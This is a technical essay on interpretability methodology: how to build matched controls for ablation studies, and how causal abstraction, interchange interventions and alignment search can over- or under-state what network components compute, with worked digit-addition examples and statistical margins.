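Since larger changes to the hidden state usually do more harm, a control should also change it by the same amount as the targeted ablation. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a control for sparse autoencoder features. They had each model answer a question directly and then again after writing out its reasoning, and identified the features that were active at the point of answering both times. They subtracted these features from the hidden state and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

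For the control, they randomly picked features that were active only in the direct answer until their combined contribution to the hidden state was a vector about as long as the shared features' contribution. They also tried removing as many of the largest active features as there were shared features. The table gives averages over layers for four of their 20 combinations of model and test.

| Model and test | Shared features | Other active features | Damage, shared | Damage, size-matched | Damage, largest |
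|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, OpenBookQA | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ARC-Easy | 48.1 | 51.9 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LogiQA | 56.7 | 36.4 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 13.4 | 4.2 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, the size-matched features did at most about a fifth as much damage as the targeted ones, so the size of the change can't explain most of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B they did nearly half as much, and a close match was also hard because about four features had to equal the combined size of thirteen. If the features point in unrelated directions, the four would need to be about 1.8 times as large on average as the thirteen.

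Removing the largest features did almost exactly as much damage as removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues count this in favor of the shared features, which are nearly as influential as the largest even though they weren't chosen for size. But the two sets may contain mostly the same features, since a feature that is strongly active in one run is likely to be active in the other. If so, the damage is not evidence that these features are important because they are reused in the written reasoning.

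A control can also match the target on the wrong measure of size. *Borrowed Geometry* found that ablating one head in layer 26 did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output weights. A head's effect on the hidden state depends on its activations multiplied by its output weights, so matching only one leaves the other free to differ.

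### The same frequency and strength of activity

Zeroing a feature has no effect on tokens where it is already zero. Zeroing frequently active features therefore disturbs a model at more tokens than zeroing rarely active ones.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, matched features on this property. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an irrelevant feature to its hidden state at every token. In one case, they pushed it towards human body positions while it was explaining probability. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a better answer. The model restarted successfully in this way in 3.8% of about 4,900 responses.

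They then looked for features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with the right or the wrong question. Zeroing the 26 features they found lowered the rate of successful restarts to 2.8%. Zeroing 26 random features of similar frequency and strength gave 4.2%, a rise within the margin of error. The fall is therefore not what one would expect from removing just any 26 similarly active features.

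McKenzie and colleagues used only three random sets, so their evidence is weaker than you might expect from thousands of responses. Even if the targeted set lowered the rate more than all three, a rank test could not give a p-value below 1/4. More responses make the estimate of each set's rate more precise, but they don't show how much the rate varies between sets.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested 20 new prompts, because they had used the original ones to find the features. The rate of successful restarts was 5.0% normally and 3.8% with all 26 features zeroed, or roughly 12 restarts against 9, with about 240 responses in each condition.

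The random features may have been a poor match for the targeted ones during the test. McKenzie and colleagues measured the features' frequency and strength on ordinary responses, when the model wasn't being pushed off topic. In responses where the model corrected itself, the targeted features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passages as in responses without a correction. Unless the random features also became more active, zeroing the targeted ones removed more from the hidden state.

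*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), which looks for features that align with human brain activity, reports a mismatch of this kind. It matched control features to the targeted ones on frequency and strength after averaging hidden states over each interval of a brain scan. But the ablation acts on single tokens, where the control features carried less activation than the targeted ones.

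### The same displacement in standard deviations

Replacing a neuron's value with an average changes some neurons' values much more than others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons whose values on one language differ from their values on the others, then replaces each neuron's value with its average over the other languages. This selection rule favors neurons whose values the replacement will change a lot, so the size of the change is an obvious alternative explanation for the damage.

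The paper's control uses other neurons chosen at random, as many in each layer as there are targeted neurons, and shifts each by as many of its own standard deviations as a targeted neuron (between 1.6 and 2.2). In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons raised the loss on the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the targeted neurons. Shifting the random neurons therefore raised perplexity by about 1%, while shifting the targeted ones multiplied it by about 3.3.

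So displacement in standard deviations explains only about 1% of the damage. Raw distance could still matter, because a shift of two standard deviations is 6 units for a neuron with a standard deviation of 3, but 0.2 units for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The targeted neurons could have changed the hidden state more, through larger raw shifts or larger output weights.

The paper also reports that ablating the targeted neurons hurt performance on the other languages by only 0.006, while ablating random neurons hurt all languages equally. The method itself partly produces this contrast. Setting an English neuron to its non-English average changes its value a lot on English text but only a little on French text, where its value was probably already near that average. A random neuron has similar averages in all languages, so the same replacement disturbs them all. A fairer test of selectivity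 would use control neurons whose values also change more on the target language than on the others.

### Checking the size of each edit

Matching in advance doesn't guarantee that the edits turn out equal, so Eftekharizadeh also measured them afterwards. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a one-sentence hint in which an expert endorses a wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model uses the hint internally when it explains its answer.

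Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the hidden state that represent which option the hint named. One test erased the hidden state's component along such a direction and measured how this affected the model's prediction for the start of its explanation. Another replaced that component with its value under a hint for a different option. Both tests used control directions of the same length as the fitted ones.

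Erasing directions of equal length can change the hidden state by different amounts. If the hidden state is (10, 1), erasing the part along (1, 0) removes 10, while erasing the part along (0, 1) removes 1.

The measured edits differed enough in size to mislead in both directions. When Eftekharizadeh erased directions in Qwen3-8B, the edits for the two kinds of control were about 1.6 and 3.4 times as large as the edit for the hint. Oversized control edits can do extra damage and hide a real effect. The replacement test in Llama-3.2-1B was the only result in four models to meet the criterion Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance. But in that test the edit for the hint was about 3 and 12 times as large as the control edits, which could explain why it had more effect.

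In the most informative comparison, on Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the hint direction had more effect than erasing a random direction with the same statistical spread as the hidden states, even though the random direction's edit was 1.9 times as large. That control alone would have made the result look specific to the hint. For the second control, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels that recorded which option each hint named, then repeated the whole fitting procedure. The resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with an edit of about the same size.

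Most of the effect therefore came from something that the fitting procedure picks up even without correct information about the hint. The full effect was also only about 0.3% of the effect of changing the hint itself. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests didn't establish that the model uses the hint, but doesn't rule it out, because the model could use the hint through parts of the network that the study didn't edit.

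Shuffling labels would also help with scores that predict damage. A researcher looking for grammar neurons could shuffle which sentences are labeled grammatical, rescore all neurons and remove the new top scorers. If removing these does nearly as much damage as removing the original set, the procedure mostly finds neurons that matter for any task of that form. A random set can't reveal this, because the selection procedure didn't choose it.

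### When a match is impossible or removes too much

Each added condition leaves fewer components to choose from. Of the 481 million possible sets of five heads in GPT-2 small, Huang could use only 10,164 after matching the layers and excluding the chosen heads. Matching size and activity as well would have left far fewer. A super weight probably has no size-matched control.

If no control edit is as large as the full ablation, a researcher can shrink the targeted edit to match. Suppose the largest available control changes the hidden state by 5 units and the full ablation changes it by 50. The researcher can remove a tenth of the targeted contribution and compare two edits of 5 units. This tests whether the targeted component matters more per unit of change. It doesn't show whether removing the whole component does more damage than an equally large control edit would, since a network may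 tolerate small changes and fail at large ones.

Matching on size can also hide a real effect when the mechanism depends on size, because it controls for the mechanism too. Qiu and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions control the scale of all the others. Suppose a network has two very large dimensions that do this, and removing either one breaks the model. If a researcher uses one as the size-matched control for the other, the gap is zero, even though both dimensions do what the researcher suspected.

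In *Borrowed Geometry*, ablating the head in layer 26 may do damage only because its output weights are large, or training may have made those weights large so that what the head computes has a strong effect. The matched comparison can't separate these possibilities. Its ratio of 1.2 shows that the head is barely more important than others with equally large output weights. The ratio of 2.8 shows that it is more important than others with equally large activations. Reporting both ratios is more informative than choosing one as the correct control.

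## What would show that components implement a computation?

A well-controlled ablation gap can show that a network relies on certain components for a task. It doesn't show what those components compute, because the experiment has only two conditions, intact and ablated. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes an ablation study as a causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is on when the components are ablated. None of these represents anything the network might compute between input and output, such as a sum or a belief, so the experiment can't show how the network uses it.

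To test whether a network implements a computation, a researcher has to write down the computation's intermediate steps and check whether parts of the network behave like those steps. If they do, the computation is called a causal abstraction of the network.

### A causal model and a map

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Intervening on the model means fixing a variable at a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A neural network is also a causal model, with very many variables.

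The second ingredient is a map between the two, which Geiger and colleagues call an alignment. It gives each variable in the small model a set of components and a function that translates the values of those components into a value of the variable. No component belongs to more than one set, and some may belong to none.

The small model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the map can translate,

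translate(network after i) = model after translate(i)

In words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the model.

Most settings of a network's components never occur on any real input, so it is unclear which values in the causal model they should correspond to. Interchange interventions avoid these settings. The researcher runs the network on a base input but overwrites the components matched with one variable, using their values from a run on a source input. The researcher then does the same in the causal model, running it on the base input but giving that variable its value from the source input. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output.

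Resample ablation overwrites components in the same way as an interchange intervention, but the researcher measures only how much worse the output gets. In an interchange intervention, the researcher predicts a specific output, which is often the wrong answer to the base input. General damage is unlikely to produce that wrong answer repeatedly.

### Adding three digits

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. (The example is adapted from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which introduced the method with a similar one.) The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits and then the third:

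S = a + b, Y = S + c

The network has three units, u₁ = a + b, u₂ = c and u₃ = 100, and its output is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 100. The table compares zero ablation with a swap in which the base input is (1, 3, 4) and the source is (2, 5, 6). The network normally outputs 8 on the base input. With S taken from the source (2 + 5 = 7), the hypothesis predicts an output of 7 + 4 = 11.

| Unit | Average error when set to zero | Output after copying the unit from the source | Interchange accuracy for S, over all inputs |
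|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 9 | 11 | 100% |
| u₂ | 4.5 | 10 | 5.5% |
| u₃ | 100 | 8 | 6.7% |

Zeroing u₃ does by far the most damage, although u₃ has nothing to do with the digits. It is a constant that the rest of the network depends on, like the massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced with their averages, so copying its value from another input changes nothing. Zeroing the unit that carries the sum does less than a tenth as much damage, but that unit is the only one that passes the test.

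The 6.7% for u₃ is the chance that two sums agree. Since the swap has no effect, the output matches the prediction only when the source has the same a + b as the base. One pair of digits adds up to 0, two pairs add up to 1, and so on, rising to ten pairs for 9 and falling back to one pair for 18. Squaring these counts and adding them gives 670 matches among the 10,000 combinations of base and source.

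A useless component can therefore score well above zero, and how far above depends on the task. If the output is yes or no with equal probability, a swap that does nothing will match about half of the predictions. An accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence in the digit task but almost none in a yes-or-no task. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues addresses this by requiring some swaps for which the hypothesis predicts a changed output. If only those swaps are counted, u₃ scores 0% and u₁ still scores 100%.

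### Has the network formed the sum yet?

Now suppose the network has two units, v₁ = a and v₂ = b, in place of u₁, and adds them only when it computes the output. We can match S with the pair and translate the pair into S by adding the two values. Copying both units from the source gives 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 again, and the accuracy over all inputs is still 100%. But the sum at that point comes from the translation function, since the network has not yet added the two values.

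Copying only v₁ from the source (5, 2, 4) into the base (2, 5, 4), which has the same a + b, distinguishes the two-unit network from one that has already reduced the first two digits to their sum. A network that had done so would hold the same value on both inputs, so copying any part of it would leave the output at 11. In the two-unit network, copying v₁ changes the output to 5 + 5 + 4 = 14.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes replacements of this kind throughout a network. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant carry values from randomly chosen inputs. A component matched with a variable takes its value from a random input that gives the variable the same value. The score is the share of the network's performance that survives. In the first digit network, u₃ can come from any input and u₁ from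 any input with the same sum, so every answer stays right. In the two-unit network, v₁ and v₂ come from separate inputs. If the sum should be 7, v₁ might be 3, from (3, 4), and v₂ might be 2, from (5, 2). These values add up to 5, so performance falls. But scrubbing tests only changes that should make no difference, and never gives S a new value to compare the output with a prediction.

### Finding a variable in a trained network

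The units in the digit example each hold one quantity. In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that hold the inputs x₁ and x₂ in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Copying y₁ from another input transfers a mixture of x₁ and x₂. The combination 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂ equals x₁ exactly, so a swap along that direction changes only x₁.

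Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training a rotation of the hidden state while keeping the network's own weights fixed. The method rotates the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between inputs, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the resulting outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this search to a real version of the digit problem. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. At each of its 12 layers, they looked for a set of 256 directions that behaved like one of seven quantities: X, Y, Z, the sum of any two, or the sum of all three.

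Up to layer 4, X, Y and Z could be swapped separately with high accuracy, so the model had not yet added them. By layer 11, only the total could be swapped. In between, every hypothesis except the total was only partly accurate. Among the sums of two numbers, X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X with Y before it reaches Z.

The hypothesis about the total scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the three numbers were still separate. This is the two-unit problem in a trained model. A large enough set of directions can carry everything the answer depends on, whether or not the model has added the numbers. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it contains no intermediate step. Someone who tested only the total would have found perfect accuracy in the first layer and might have concluded that GPT-2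 adds the numbers there.

### What a partly accurate hypothesis means

Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a hypothesis that matches 70% of swaps. It might describe the network correctly on most inputs, or it might be misleading and just happen to give many of the same outputs.

In a 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences with several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT classified 88.5% of test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network. They hypothesized that BERT works out the relation between two matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and then uses it to reach the final answer. They looked for inputs on which this hypothesis holds without exception.

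They took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and made a swap for every ordered pair, which came to a million swaps at each location they tested. Then they searched for the largest group of examples in which every swap between two members, in both directions, gave the predicted output. BERT had a substantial group for almost all the phrases, and the LSTM's groups were much smaller.

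Choosing the group after the swaps guarantees perfect accuracy within it, so the evidence is the group's size and the comparison with another network. The swaps were also more selective than a probe, a classifier trained to read a variable from the hidden state. For the relation between the object phrases, probes succeeded at nearly all locations, while swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. So at most locations the information was present, but BERT did not use it in the way the hypothesis required.

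Requiring perfection is strict, because one failed swap excludes an example from the group. Pîslar and colleagues instead let different hypotheses cover different inputs, with the trivial one as a fallback. They measured what share of inputs the non-trivial hypotheses could cover at a chosen accuracy. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated short logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". No single hypothesis about one variable covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs at 100% accuracy, but a combination of two hypotheses covered 75%.

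More hypotheses also make it easier to fit the results. Pîslar and colleagues assigned inputs to hypotheses according to which swaps had worked, so some improvement was likely whether or not the hypotheses were correct. Stronger evidence would be a simple rule that holds on new inputs, for instance that the model adds X and Y first whenever X is at most 3.

### A flexible enough map fits almost anything

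In the two-unit network, the translation function supplied a step the network had not carried out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can happen in almost every case. If the translation function can be any reversible function of each layer's hidden state, every algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under interventions built from values that real inputs produce.

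The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs give the same hidden state at any layer.
- Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because no two inputs share a hidden state, the map can recover the whole input from any layer. Because every output is reachable, the map can also convert its result into a hidden state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. As a simplified example, suppose a layer stores the digits (1, 3, 4) as the number 134, and later layers add its digits. To change S from 4 to 7, a flexible map can replace 134 with 704. The network then outputs 11, as predicted, but only because the map can add.

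In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was IOI, which is completing a sentence with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy on sentences held out from the map's training reached 100% in models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they could not have been using the algorithm.

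An apparent finding about where a network represents information also disappeared when the map was more flexible. A small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations as the map, accuracy for the two intermediate values, whether each pair was equal, dropped sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the network keeps them in its earlier layers. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at all three layers.

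One way to make the test stricter is to allow only rotations, as distributed alignment search does. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only once training was complete, so the restricted test did distinguish a trained model from a random one. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. They see no principled way to choose between the risk of missing a real variable with simple maps and the risk of finding one in any network with complex maps.

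A second reply is that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this, and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained maps for an algorithm whose intermediate variable was just a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map.

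The most useful safeguard is probably to fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to a copy of the network with random weights. If the trained network scores 97% and the random copy scores 95%, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the map. If the random copy scores 50%, the trained network must have contributed something.

### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

Even a single direction can be misleading. Suppose a network computes a yes-or-no answer without using two of its units, d and e. Unit d is 1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, but it has no influence because no later layer uses it. Unit e is 0 on every input, but later layers would answer yes if it rose to 1.

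We now swap along the direction that combines d and e equally. The two units are (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input. The swap has to raise d + e from −1 to 1, and it divides this increase of 2 equally between the units, which gives (0, 1). Unit e now has a value it never takes on a real input, and the answer changes from no to yes. The direction seems to carry the answer, although neither unit helps produce it.

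Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. According to the summary in Lin and Liu (2026), *Position*, patching the direction that appeared to represent a feature changed behavior as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace had the same effect. The first result therefore did not single out the feature's direction. Lin and Liu call the missing assumption pathway exclusivity, meaning that the intervention must not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant.

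Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024, and the dispute continues. One defense of these swaps is that a direction isn't suspect merely because it mixes several units. In the example with coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, x₁ lies along such a mixture, and the network uses it.

Researchers can often tell the two cases apart with a larger swap. Copying both d and e in full from the source gives (1, 0), which leaves e at 0 and the answer at no. A swap of part of a hidden state that changes the answer when a swap of the whole state does not is a warning sign. In the rotated example, copying both neurons in full changes both x₁ and x₂, so the effect of x₁ remains. The check is less decisive in a large network, where the rest of a layer may carry information that counteracts the swap. Researchers can also compare the values that a swap creates with those that occur on real inputs.

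### Several algorithms for one network

Competing hypotheses can each pass every swap. Sutter and colleagues credit Méloux and colleagues (2025) with showing that many algorithms can align with the same network.

The digit network, for example, holds a, b and c separately and adds them in a single step. Matching a + b with the first two units gives 100% accuracy, as does matching b + c with the last two, or a + c with the first and third. Three algorithms that add the digits in different orders therefore all fit perfectly, even though the network follows none of those orders.

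The rival algorithms fail in the original network, where u₁ already holds a + b. To test b + c there, the researcher would have to copy both u₁ and u₂, which also copies a from the source. With the base (1, 3, 4) and the source (2, 5, 6), the hypothesis predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, but the network outputs 13. The number of algorithms that pass the test thus depends on the network, and it is worth testing the most plausible rivals before settling on one.

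The same uncertainty affects the choice of components. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested groups of 3 to 13 attention heads that may perform IOI in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on an altered sentence, restored the heads' values from the original one, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. The 3-head group recovered 96.4% and the 13-head group 97.2%. Either score would look excellent if reported alone, and the two together give little reason to prefer one account to the other. Backup heads, which can take over when the main ones fail, make it even harder to decide which heads belong to the mechanism.

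Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers claim only what holds for every hypothesis in an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. In the two-unit network, this would mean reporting that the output adds three separate quantities, without naming an order. New kinds of intervention can make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to distinguish two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetized.

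For some purposes, the choice within the class doesn't matter. All three orders correctly predict how the two-unit network will respond to a change in a digit. But the choice matters if someone plans to edit the network, because an attempt to alter "the sum of a and b" would fail if the network contains no such sum.

### What different kinds of evidence identify

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, that doesn't show that the layer causes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations shows whether they cause refusal, but only for the prompts and edits the researcher tested.

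A claim about an individual case goes further. Suppose a user has tricked the model into answering a harmful request. One can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. Even a correct answer would apply only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the network works. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often draw conclusions at this third level from evidence at the first or second. For example, people describe a sparse autoencoder's features as *the* concepts the network uses, but justifying that description would require showing that no other set of features fits equally well.

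Lin and Liu looked at how often papers state the assumptions that link their experiments to causal conclusions. They chose ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, activation patching and probing, and one person coded each paper.

| What the audit looked for | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| A section devoted to these assumptions | none |
| Some discussion of them / no explicit statement | 6 / 4 |
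| A test that could prove an assumption wrong | none |
| A partial check of how results depend on the assumptions | 3 |
| A performance score treated as causal support, with no separate statement of assumptions | 5 fully, 3 partly |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both mainly methodological critiques. Lin and Liu are concerned that a high score for an explanation, such as interchange accuracy, shows what happened under an intervention but not why the result singles out one mechanism. They list two assumptions of causal abstraction that usually go unstated, that the match between network and algorithm persists under intervention and that the search for a map finds real matches rather than statistical artifacts. The second assumption clearly fails for the random Pythia models.

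Ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the omission is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. They added a second audit of 30 papers with two coders, and again found no section devoted to the assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether such a section exists. The coders also agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. The first audit is the better evidence, though it is smaller, because it examined the main texts.

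Lin and Liu propose that a paper with a causal claim should state its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For the two-unit digit network, an author might write that the result depends on the pair of units holding only the sum. Swapping v₁ alone would test that assumption and refute it.

### How precise is an interchange score?

Researchers usually estimate interchange accuracy from a few thousand swaps. Asiaee's paper provides error margins that hold for any score between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, then with 95% confidence the true score lies within

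√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps, this is about 4 percentage points.

People often check results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. This makes the simple margin too narrow, because a fluctuating score will sometimes pass a threshold by luck. Asiaee instead uses a margin that holds at all possible stopping points simultaneously. The basic version divides the 5% risk of error among those points, which widens the margin after 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points. A more complex version adapts to how much the results vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps when accuracy was high.

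Asiaee tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. Each test's hypothesis was that a smaller network, which kept 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer, would respond to swaps as the original does. Each swap copied the values of a random selection of those 256 units from one image's run to another's, in both networks. Asiaee then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. Each unit had a 10% chance of being copied in mild swaps and a 50% chance in severe ones.

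| How Asiaee made the smaller network | Accuracy, mild swaps | Accuracy, severe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activity varies most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units and adjust the weights to compensate | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

A random choice of units scored 95.4% under mild swaps, so an interchange score needs a random baseline just as an ablation does. The best method beat the random one by 4 points under mild swaps and by 17 under severe swaps, but none of the smaller networks came near 90% under severe swaps. The same explanation can therefore look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on how much of the hidden state the researcher swaps.

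Asiaee compared merging units with random selection on the same severe swaps, and merging did better by 3.3 points. Whether this shows a real difference depends on which margin of error is used. The basic margin is 6.7 points, so the difference could be zero, but the adaptive margin is 1.6 points, which excludes zero.

These margins cover only the error from testing a limited number of swaps. Asiaee distinguishes this error from the question of whether the map captures the network's real causal structure, which more swaps of the same kind can't answer. In the two-unit digit network, even a million swaps of both units together would not show that the network had not yet added the digits.
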